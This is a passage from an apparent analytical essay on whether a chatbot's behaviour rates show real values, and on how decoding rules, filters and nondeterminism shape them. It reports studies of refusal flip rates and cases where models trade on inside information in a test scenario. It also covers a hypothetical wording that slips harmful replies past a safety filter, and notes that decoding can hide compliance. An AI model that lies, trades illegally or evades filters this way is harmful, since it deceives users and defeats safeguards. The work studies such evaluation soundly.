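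They use their third case to warn against relying on a single context, however. They imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer's lies to each buyer may not vary between samples, and the deception shows only when someone compares the two conversations. Steady answers in one context are therefore also weak evidence of a settled value.

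### No value at all

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that picking tokens from a distribution does not amount to making a choice. The paper's conclusion concerns moral responsibility, and it reaches it in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
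3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, lack both requirements.
5. Such systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean "aboutness". A person who sees a dog has a thought about the dog, and the thought means something to her. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only to the people who read it. Keshet calls the first kind of intentionality intrinsic and the second derived, and classes the output of language models as derived.

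The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. Keshet supports it partly with older arguments by the philosopher John Searle, who held that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding, and by Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning. Keshet adds that when the same prompt gives different replies, the variation comes from random selection, and the system does not weigh the alternatives or commit to one.

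Despite that last point, our 70/30 split is not evidence against the chatbot having values on Keshet's own terms. Keshet lists greedy decoding among the ways of picking tokens, and holds that free will depends on acting for reasons and owning one's actions, whether or not the outcome was predetermined. A chatbot that gave the honest reply a hundred times out of a hundred would fail the fourth step too. Randomness doesn't rule out commitment either, since a woman who tosses a coin to choose between two job offers and then moves to another city for the winning one has committed herself. The argument depends on the chatbot's lack of commitment and would be just as strong without the point about randomness.

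The truth of the fourth step is harder to settle. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality might be physically realized, so describing a system as a statistical computation cannot by itself show that the system lacks it. A brain can also be described at a low level without mentioning reasons. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage, but developers commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes replies sampled from the model.

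In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) challenge the older arguments. They cite a study of a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, trained to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. They also discuss experiments that edit such activity to see whether the output changes accordingly, which would show that the model uses the information. They conclude that language models represent the world. This weakens the comparison with the thermometer, although Keshet could reply that a representation may guide a system's behavior without meaning anything to the system.

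Keshet answers four objections: that treating a system as having beliefs is enough for it to have them, that mental states are just functional roles, that free will is compatible with determinism, and that models produce good moral reasoning. The reply to the last objection is relevant to our case. Keshet argues that a model may assert in one context that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, but cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Researchers could test part of this by showing the chatbot its honest and loyal replies side by side, asking which it stands by, and checking whether its later advice follows its answer. If it does, that would weaken the claim that models cannot reconcile such conflicts, though it would not show that the commitment meant anything to the chatbot.

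Inferring "has no values" from "not responsible" also requires the premise that only agents capable of commitment can value anything, which many philosophers of mind would reject. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, which doesn't require inner ownership. Other theories require more, for example that the agent be disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of getting what it desires, and under those a chatbot without feelings would have no desires.

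Even Stalnaker's view requires a pattern of action across many circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find one in simulated villagers controlled by a language model. One villager, whose written goal is to hold a Valentine's Day party, invites every resident. A line of advice about a friend who left early shows much less of a pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models' output is stable enough to count as acting on goals, and a 70/30 split does matter to that question. Some readers took Shanahan's earlier writing to mean that chatbots are mere next-token predictors, but he rejects that interpretation. He asks how appropriate it is to use a word such as "belief", and thinks it becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to act and to check things for themselves.

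### Raising the stakes

The remaining readings predict different effects when the context changes. Suppose researchers raise the cost of honesty to the friend from a mild warning to a pay cut to dismissal, and measure the behavior rate at each level. The figures in the table are invented but representative. In the first two rows, the rate is σ(0.85 − a × cost), where the slope a is 1 in the first row and 5 in the second. In the last two, the honest preference or character gives way at a cost of 1.5.

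| Reading | Honest replies at cost 0 | At cost 1 | At cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded value | 70% | 46% | 24% |
| Near indifference | 70% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Fixed preference, 30% slips | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Two fixed characters | 70% | 70% | 0% |

If a system holds a value by degrees, its answers shift gradually as the pressure on that value changes. If the system is nearly indifferent, its answers shift abruptly, because a little pressure is enough to decide the choice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a similar example with money. A system with a slight preference for red might take a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but it would need a much stronger preference to pass up a blue pot holding $200.

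If a model has a fixed preference and sometimes slips, its rate of honest answers stays the same as the stakes change until the preference flips, after which the honest answers are the slips. This assumes that slips are equally likely at any stakes. If noise instead disturbs the strength of the preference, slips become more common as the options get closer to evenly matched, and the rate follows a smooth curve like that of a graded value. The two accounts then predict the same behavior and differ in little except wording.

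A mixture of characters can also look like a graded value. If each character stops being honest at a different point as the downsides of honesty grow, the average over many characters declines smoothly. A response curve built from single questions therefore cannot distinguish one moderately honest character from many characters with different thresholds.

### Two questions in one conversation

A second question in the same conversation can distinguish a single character whose answers vary from a mix of fixed characters. Suppose the user then asks about a cousin who dented a borrowed car, and that this question also gets 70% honest replies when asked alone. If a single character answers each question independently, both replies are honest in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of conversations, both are loyal in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and they differ in the other 42%. If each conversation settles on one of two fixed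 characters, both replies are honest in 70% of conversations and loyal in 30%, and they never differ. Asking the questions in separate conversations would not help, because separate requests are independent under every reading.

Intermediate cases follow a simple rule. Let q be the chance of an honest reply in a given conversation, averaging 0.7 across conversations, and let V be the variance of q, which measures how much conversations differ. Then

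both honest = 0.49 + V
both loyal = 0.09 + V
split = 0.42 − 2V

Two fixed characters give the largest possible variance, 0.21. The variance is 0.04 for the even mixture of characters who are honest 90% and 50% of the time.

| | Both honest | Both loyal | Split | Second reply honest after an honest first | After a loyal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replies (V = 0) | 49% | 9% | 42% | 70% | 70% |
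| 90% and 50% characters (V = 0.04) | 53% | 13% | 34% | 76% | 57% |
| Two fixed characters (V = 0.21) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A few dozen conversations would distinguish the extremes, but an experimenter would need about 300 to have an 80% chance of telling a split rate of 34% from one of 42%.

Correlated replies do not prove that a character existed before the first reply. A standard chatbot carries only text from one reply to the next, including any hidden reasoning that the software keeps. The selection therefore happens in the first reply, as the twenty-questions example suggests, and a habit of repeating earlier answers would produce the same correlation as a character. Researchers could probe this by having the first reply also mention something irrelevant, such as a liking for short sentences, and checking whether that carries over as strongly as the loyalty does.

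Because only the text matters, experimenters can also write the first reply themselves and measure the last two columns of the table directly. We know of no published study that has run the two-question test on a pair of competing values, though one may exist. The closest we know of is an experiment in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now several generations old.

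Ward and colleagues defined a character trait as a score computed from a model's behavior, such as the percentage of truthful answers. They counted a model as exhibiting the trait more consistently when its scores had a smaller mean squared deviation from that value. In one experiment, they drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to gay people and similar topics, scored the answers and repeated the process 100 times. Of the models they compared, GPT-4 had the least hostile scores and the narrowest spread.

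By this definition, the chatbot quite consistently exhibits the trait of being 70% honest, because if each score covers 100 replies, its scores will fall between about 61% and 79% in 95 batches out of 100. A chatbot that tossed a fair coin to decide whether to be honest would consistently exhibit the trait of being 50% honest. Consistency in this sense shows that a rate is stable, which matters to propensity theorists, but it does not show that anything we should call a value produces the rate.

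Their work on whole conversations is more useful here. They called a trait stationary if its distribution stays the same over an interaction, and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behavior. Honesty would be stationary if the model drew each reply independently, and reflective if all the replies in a conversation came from one of two fixed characters. To test this, they began conversations with prepared answers of varying harmfulness or truthfulness, then scored the model's next answers.

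The results differed by model and by trait. GPT-4's harmfulness stayed about the same whatever the prepared answers contained, while the harmfulness of an older model, davinci, rose and fell with theirs. Ten false prepared answers barely changed GPT-4's average truthfulness, but they made its scores vary much more from one conversation to another. Longer runs of false answers made GPT-4's own answers less truthful. A trait could therefore look fixed in a test with a single earlier reply but shift in a longer conversation.

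## Whether the propensity belongs to the weights, the decoding rule or the deployed system

If a chatbot gives honest advice in 70% of its replies about the friend who left work early, that figure could describe the weights and the next-token distributions they produce, the weights together with a decoding rule, or the product that a company runs, with its system prompt and filters. Popper's view that a propensity belongs to the whole arrangement supports assigning the propensity to the product, but everyday talk about values favors the weights, because people expect a value to stay with its holder when the surroundings change.

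Voudouris and colleagues treat specifying which system is being measured as the first step of any measurement. They regard the raw model, the model with its sampling method and safety filters, and the full product with its search tools and fact-checkers as different systems with different dispositions. Test scores often don't separate these systems, and some also reflect the people taking part. When testers measure how much a chatbot helps volunteers hack a computer, the result may depend more on the volunteers' skill and motivation than on the chatbot.

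### The glass in the box

Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is just as fragile inside the box, but the glass and box together survive a knock that would break the glass alone. They think no single choice of what to evaluate is always correct. In their view, every evaluation should cover the system people use, but safety evaluators may also need to study the model underneath, because filters can fail, just as a hard enough shake can break a glass in its box.

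Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request in 20% of its replies, and a filter blocks 95% of those, so the product complies 1% of the time. A rival product has no filter, but its model also complies only 1% of the time. Then someone finds a wording that gets half of the harmful replies past the filter. If the wording has no effect on the models themselves, the first product's rate rises to 10% and the rival's stays at 1%.

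Anthropic sells something close to the same model with and without safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block restricted content. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the two models as having the same capabilities, though their weights may differ, and lists the classifiers on Fable 5.1 among the differences between them. Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved customers. When a classifier declines a request, the customer's software can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so the reply may come from a different model.

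According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Amazon's page for cloud customers using the model, refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. A tester who only counted refusals might conclude that the model itself had become more cautious. A classifier's refusals are labeled by restriction category, so developers can count them separately.

The comparison with the glass works well for filters but less well for decoding rules. Someone can drop a glass without a box or run a model without a filter, but nobody can get a reply from the weights without some way of picking tokens. The decoding rule is more like the way someone throws a die, since every throw has to be made in some way.

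### How decoding can reverse the verdict

Suppose the first token of the reply determines the advice about the friend. "Tell" has a probability of 0.40 and always leads the chatbot to recommend honesty. "Cover" and "Protect" have a probability of 0.30 each and always lead it to recommend loyalty. Greedy decoding picks "Tell" every time, so the chatbot always recommends honesty. With sampling at temperature 1, it recommends loyalty 60% of the time.

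At other temperatures, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so

P(honest) = 0.4^(1/T) / (0.4^(1/T) + 2 × 0.3^(1/T))

The two kinds of advice are equally common when (0.4/0.3)^(1/T) = 2, which gives T = ln(4/3) / ln 2, or about 0.415.

| Decoding rule | Honest advice | Loyal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 68% | 32% |
| Temperature 0.415 | 50% | 50% |
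| Temperature 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 2 | 37% | 63% |
| Top-p at 0.6, temperature 1 | 57% | 43% |

The weights and the question are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.415 makes the advice less predictable here, although people often describe a lower temperature as making a model more predictable.

The reversal happens because temperature acts on tokens, while a value concerns the meaning of a whole reply, and a chatbot can word the same advice in many ways. The loyal replies lose under greedy decoding because their probability is split among different first tokens, just as two similar candidates in an election can split a majority and let a third win with 40% of the vote. If training had taught the model to begin all the loyal replies with "Cover", that token would have a probability of 0.60, and greedy decoding would give loyal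 advice every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would still give it 60% of the time.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, define the probability of a meaning by the same kind of sum as the behavior rate. Greedy decoding picks the largest single item without computing this sum. In our example, a program that estimated the sum first would give the opposite result. It could draw 101 replies at temperature 1 and return the advice that most of them give, which would be loyal about 98% of the time.

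Few real replies depend on a single word in this way, and experiments are needed to determine how much temperature changes behavior in practice. But the example does show that the common shortcut of running a model greedily and calling the result its true preference is unsound.

### The case for temperature 1

If a model has a decoding setting of its own, the obvious candidate is temperature 1. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights to make real text as probable as possible. They measure the fit by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They calculate p with the softmax at temperature 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

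Suppose a passage continues with one word 70% of the time and with another 30% of the time. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has a cross-entropy of 0.611. Sampling it at temperature 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.845 and 0.155, which fit the text worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.677. Only temperature 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged.

The argument depends on how the model was trained, because the scores alone do not determine a temperature. If a developer doubled every score inside the network and sampled at temperature 2 instead of 1, the output probabilities would be the same. Likewise, sampling at temperature 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the scores and sampling at temperature 1. The line between the weights and the decoding rule is therefore partly a matter of convention.

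One objection is that the learned distribution describes text, and how often people write something is different from how strongly anyone prefers it. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. A model completing a sentence about a toss will tend to write "heads", partly because "heads" is more common in its training data. A model reporting the coin's bias should give the true probability. A model guessing the next toss should always name the more likely side, because that makes it right most often. Temperature 1 matches the first of these three distributions. Wagner and Abend also cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow one.

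Advice about the friend is more like the guess than the completed sentence. Wagner and Abend hold that a system meant to give good answers should always give the one with the highest score. On that view, if honesty is the better advice, the 30% of replies that favor loyalty are errors that result from sampling at temperature 1. *Express Your Doubts* (2026), a position paper on using token probabilities to estimate the chances of real events, concludes that the only theoretically sound method is to have the model include probabilities in its answer. A tester could likewise ask a chatbot how heavily it weighs honesty against loyalty, but its answer would also be sampled.

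Later training also changes what temperature 1 means. When reinforcement learning rewards the replies that people prefer, a model could earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on the single best reply. As Wagner and Abend point out, developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. If the penalty takes its usual form, the ideal result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

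where p₀(y) is the probability of reply y before this stage, r(y) is its reward, and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose that honest advice starts at 70% and earns 1 point more than loyal advice. With β at 1, its share rises to 86%, and with β at 0.25 it rises to 99%. The people giving the rewards liked honesty equally well in both cases.

This training may be where a chatbot's values come from, so the fact that it changes the rate is not an objection. The problem is that the rate at temperature 1 depends on β as much as on the reward, and engineers may choose β for unrelated reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

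A defender of temperature 1 can still say that developers build the finished model for that setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives this some support. It strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause repetitive loops or worse reasoning. This is a good reason to test Gemini 3 at temperature 1. But it supports only the weaker claim that temperature 1 is the normal operating condition of the weights and the decoding rule together, not that the weights have a temperature of their own.

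### Settings that users cannot change

Temperature 1 is increasingly the only setting available. According to AWS, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, though both can be left unset, and it does not support top-k. Anthropic also rejects any other values for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values, but Anthropic warns in its *Release notes* that the resulting text might not carry its watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-written. This suggests that the watermark depends on how the software picks tokens, in which case the default decoding rule includes a step that customers cannot see.

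Some models accept sampling settings such as temperature but ignore them. Schmalbach, a software developer citing Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do this. An experimenter who requested temperature 0 from either model could get ordinary sampled replies and mistake their variation for a property of greedy decoding.

The evidence on OpenAI's models comes from customers. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, generally do not accept sampling settings. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the user turns reasoning off. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not return token probabilities either.

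When a provider hides a model's next-token distribution and fixes its decoding rule, outsiders can measure only the deployed product. Fixed settings have an advantage, because a published behavior rate then applies to the decoding rule customers get. But they also prevent the most direct test of whether a tendency belongs to the weights, which is to change the rule and see whether the tendency persists.

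Providers have added other settings that may matter as much. Customers of Fable 5.1 cannot turn off its hidden reasoning, but they can choose among five levels of effort. A behavior rate measured at the lowest level may not hold at the highest.

### Whether top-p removes a value or hides it

Even services that fix the temperature at 1 may not use plain sampling. In 2025, Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. Anthropic's *Release Notes* list better answers and fewer tool-use errors as the reasons. After the change, the software could discard up to 1% of the probability at each step, instead of 0.1%.

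Top-p sampling discards rare tokens, which is different from discarding rare behaviors. It always keeps a token with a probability above 1 − p, because the more probable tokens must add up to less than p. With p at 0.99, a behavior that requires four successive tokens with a probability of 2% each can still occur, about once in six million replies. But suppose 0.8% of replies are rude and they begin with 80 different words, each with a probability of 0.01%. If every other possible first word is more probable than these, top-p sampling at 0.99 removes all 80 words and therefore all the rude replies.

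Suppose a chatbot assigns 4% probability to a first word that leads to a lie and 96% to one that leads to the truth. Top-p sampling at 0.9 reduces the rate of lying to zero. The question is whether this makes the chatbot more honest or only makes it appear more honest.

One way to find out is to vary the context. Suppose that the probability of the lying word rises as the user puts more pressure on the chatbot. With top-p sampling at a threshold of 90%, the software discards the lying word while its probability is 10% or less, so the chatbot never lies. Just above 10%, the truthful word alone no longer reaches the threshold, so the software keeps the lying word and the rate of lying jumps from zero to more than 10%. A tester could therefore draw a million replies under mild pressure without seeing one lie. Under plain sampling, the rate would rise smoothly, which would give testers some warning.

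The software also selects words without regard to their meaning. If another question makes the chatbot lie with a probability of 96% and tell the truth with a probability of 4%, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the true answer. A chatbot that valued honesty should lean toward it in both cases, whereas top-p sampling favors whichever word is already most probable. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. A filter that blocked false claims would instead act on content, so a product with such a filter could tend toward honesty even if its weights did not.

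A follower of Popper could object that the lie has zero probability in the first context, and that a tendency nobody can ever observe there is not worth attributing to the product. That is correct for one context with fixed settings. But the same product is used in many contexts, and the discarded 4% helps predict how much more pressure it would take to produce a lie. It therefore seems better to say that top-p sampling hides the tendency without changing the value.

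### What survives a change of decoding rule

Temperature, top-k and top-p never make the less probable of two tokens the more probable one, though top-k and top-p may discard one or both. Top-k and top-p also preserve the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens they keep. If a reply depends on a single choice between two tokens, the behavior that is more common at one temperature is therefore more common at every temperature.

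The guarantee is weaker when there are many tokens to choose from. If a single token has more than half of the probability and always leads to honest advice, then lowering the temperature or applying top-k or top-p cannot reduce its share. Raising the temperature, however, can reduce its share to less than half. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.55 and 45 others have 0.01 each, the first token's probability falls to 14% at a temperature of 2.

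Changing the decoding rule can change a chatbot's percentages, turn a zero into a positive probability, and even reverse the ranking of two chatbots. The reversal is a problem for the requirement that dispositions allow comparison. Suppose one chatbot has the probabilities in the table above, so it gives honest advice 40% of the time at temperature 1. A second chatbot has two honest openings with probability 0.25 each and one loyal opening with probability 0.50, so it gives honest advice 50% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first chatbot gives honest advice 47% of the time and the second 33%. Under greedy decoding, the first always gives honest advice and the second never does.

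Changing the decoding rule is less likely to reverse a lopsided rate than a close one. For greedy decoding to pick an answer with a probability of 3%, every alternative must be less probable than that, so at least 33 alternatives must share the other 97%. A plain yes-or-no reply is unlikely to have that many alternatives. A long reply can have far more, since six successive choices between two words produce 64 versions. A rate of 97% at temperature 1 is therefore good evidence of how a model will answer under other decoding rules if the answer is short, but weaker evidence if it is long.

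These results suggest a way to attribute a propensity to the weights. Voudouris and colleagues count the sampling method as part of the system, but a researcher could instead vary it as a test condition, like incentives and oversight. The weights would then have a set of rates, one for each combination of context and decoding rule, and a claim that they favor honesty would have to hold over a stated range of both. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. People who run their own copies can choose any temperature and remove any filter, so the weights may be all that the copies have in common.

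## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can submit the same prompt repeatedly while changing the seed or the temperature. Because the weights and the context stay fixed, any differences between the replies must come from the decoding rule or from the hardware or software that runs the model. Researchers have used this design to test how reliably chatbots refuse harmful requests, and more recently to study how models respond to moral dilemmas and to study models that reason before they answer.

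### Refusals that come and go

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts were 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreaks added. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Larsen used no system prompt and turned off top-p and top-k sampling.

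Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each reply refused, gave partial help or complied. Larsen counted a request as flipping if its replies did not all get the same verdict. Over all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped, from 18% for Gemma 3 to 28% for Qwen 3. The table shows the percentage that flipped within the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
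|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the requests that flipped moved only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted those two as one outcome, the overall flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

A flip rate also depends on how many replies the experimenter collects, so it doesn't measure how often a model behaves a certain way. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the request will flip in 41% of batches of five replies and in 88% of batches of 20. A model that refuses a request only 55% of the time will still refuse every time in about one in 20 batches of five. The table therefore shows that temperature makes refusals less uniform, but not how likely any particular request is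 to succeed.

Larsen also measured how reliable a single reply is. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the verdict on one reply matched the majority verdict on all 20 in 92.5% of cases. When the temperature was fixed and the majority was taken over five replies, the match rate was 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly inflated because the single reply is also counted in the majority.

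The variation is concentrated in a minority of requests, since 68% of requests got the same verdict 20 times in a row. A model that gave an unusual verdict in 7.5% of its replies to every request would also score about 92.5%, but only 21% of requests would then get the same verdict all 20 times.

Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, the most common verdict appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 replies, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. Larsen suggests that models vary most where it is unclear whether a request is harmful, which fits the reading that a spread of answers marks a "close call". But the experiment cannot rule out that developers trained the models less on copyright.

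Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model responds to a request, and a model can consistently comply with harmful requests. Gemma 3 had the lowest overall flip rate but also refused least often, in 78.5% of its replies, while Qwen 3 had the highest flip rate and refused most often, in 92.5%.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested requests that several open models refuse under greedy decoding. It sampled ten replies to each request at raised temperatures, and the share of requests with at least one reply that did not refuse grew with the temperature. The paper's method sends such requests to greedy decoding, which returns the same refusal each time. Sampling from the same weights would still produce some replies that comply, so this is another case of a decoding rule that hides a tendency.

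Larsen's results may not hold for larger models, since the largest in the study had only 12 billion parameters. The study also covers only direct requests, and its two judges gave the same verdict on just 89.1% of the replies that both assessed.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 is surprising. Part of it comes from the judge, Claude, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply five times, and Claude's verdict still varied for nine of them.

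But the replies themselves also varied. Llama gave identical text across all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports similar variation in another set of safety tests. There, 12% to 58% of greedy replies repeated exactly from one run to the next, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in its blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores slightly.

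The company's engineers showed that the differences arise mainly because the order of addition depends on batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size changes with traffic, so one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which run many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gives the same answer every time.

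The engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. They got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change slows the model down, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

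Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only where two tokens have almost equal scores. The 992 to 8 split is therefore a poor measure of the probabilities that the model assigned. Both continuations may have had a probability of about 50%, and the server's traffic may have led to "Queens" most of the time. In that case, sampling at temperature 1 would have given a nearly even split.

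*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of graphics chips also affect greedy replies. The effect was especially large in reasoning models, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. A 3% rate of lying measured at temperature 0 could therefore reflect server traffic rather than how often the same model would lie under ordinary sampling.

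### Choices that hardly vary

Random sampling does not always produce varied answers. Cui and Yu (2024), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told several models how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked them to predict the number of heads in 100 more. The researchers then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model the new count and repeated the process over many rounds. They set the temperature to 1 throughout.

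A model that always scales up the count it sees, predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten, gives the same answer to the same count even though its outputs are sampled. Over repeated rounds, the count eventually reaches zero or ten heads and stays there, and the chance of ending at ten equals the starting share of heads. If a model instead draws its predictions from a stable range of expectations, the results stop depending on the starting count. Cui and Yu varied that count and found that GPT-4o mini behaved almost deterministically, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did not. But when they asked how long a man of a given age would live, all the models, including GPT-4o mini, gave varied answers.

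If one token has nearly all the probability, almost every draw at temperature 1 picks it. Whether a model's answers vary therefore depends on both the question and the model. Cui and Yu tested only two tasks, neither involving values, and the models they used are now old.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with their reasoning modes on and off. Each configuration judged every scenario three times. Depending on the configuration, the yes-or-no verdict varied on zero to seven scenarios, while the ethical theory the model named in support of its verdict, such as utilitarianism, varied more often, on four to 22.

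The results are most informative about Claude and GPT-5.5, because Madur ran the other three models at temperature 0, where little variation should remain. Three replies will also miss many minority verdicts. If a model gives the opposite verdict 10% of the time, all three replies will agree 73% of the time.

Finer scales reveal more variation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) covers 19 model configurations that rated moral questions about healthcare on five- and seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The median share of the most common rating ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. If ten ratings on a five-point scale were random, the most common would make up about 38% of them on average, not the 20% that the paper uses as its baseline. The models were still far more consistent than chance.

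*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) avoids sampling error by reading the probability of each option from the next-token distribution. This gives the exact probability of a choice in one step, whereas researchers can only estimate it for people by asking the same question repeatedly. The method works only when a single token determines the answer, so it cannot measure the probability of a decision that a model reaches after a page of reasoning.

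Temperature can make a large difference in bigger models. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) took an earlier test, in which a model acts as a stock trader and can trade illegally on inside information, and ran the same scenario 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B had violation rates indistinguishable from zero at every temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rules in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke them in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B also broke them more often at higher temperatures.

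A tester using greedy decoding would conclude that DeepSeek seldom trades on inside information, while one using a temperature of 0.6 would conclude that it usually does. Changing the temperature had little effect on the rates of Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-OSS 120B and Mistral Small 3.2, so they are better evidence of a tendency that belongs to the weights. GPT-5's rate was just as steady, but OpenAI's interface appears to accept only a temperature of 1 for GPT-5 models, so its results may come from a single setting repeated eleven times.

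A stable rate for one prompt can still be misleading. In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three workplace dilemmas at a fixed temperature of 0.7. They wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma at each of five levels of severity, and took 100 samples of every combination. In one dilemma, a company tells its assistant to point customers to the online privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer about what data the company collects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while most of the other models had average rates near 50%.

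Libert and colleagues take an average near 50% to mean that the same prompt gets opposite answers about half the time. But their averages combine the five paraphrases, so a rate of 40% could also come from two wordings that always lead to disclosure and three that never do. The answer to any one wording would then not be random.

That possibility is realistic. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases with the same morally relevant facts and severity, so it must have been at most 1% for one wording and at least 99% for the other. A researcher who repeated either prompt 100 times would have concluded that the model had a firm commitment, but the two prompts would have suggested opposite commitments.

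van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness with dilemmas from an online forum. About 38% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict when the researchers made superficial changes to the text, but not when they changed the narrator's point of view. Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness that remains after the wording is fixed, so it cannot show whether a value extends beyond that wording. Libert and colleagues leave open whether a model has an underlying policy that the wording distorts, or has no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings.

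### How the rate changes during a reply

Researchers can also stop a reply partway, keep the text so far and sample many different endings. The partial reply then acts as extra context, and the fraction of endings that show the behavior gives a new behavior rate for that point. After the first t tokens, the rate is

r(t) = P(behavior | context, first t tokens)

The rate before the first token, r(0), is the ordinary behavior rate. After the last token, nothing remains to sample, so the rate is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it does not.

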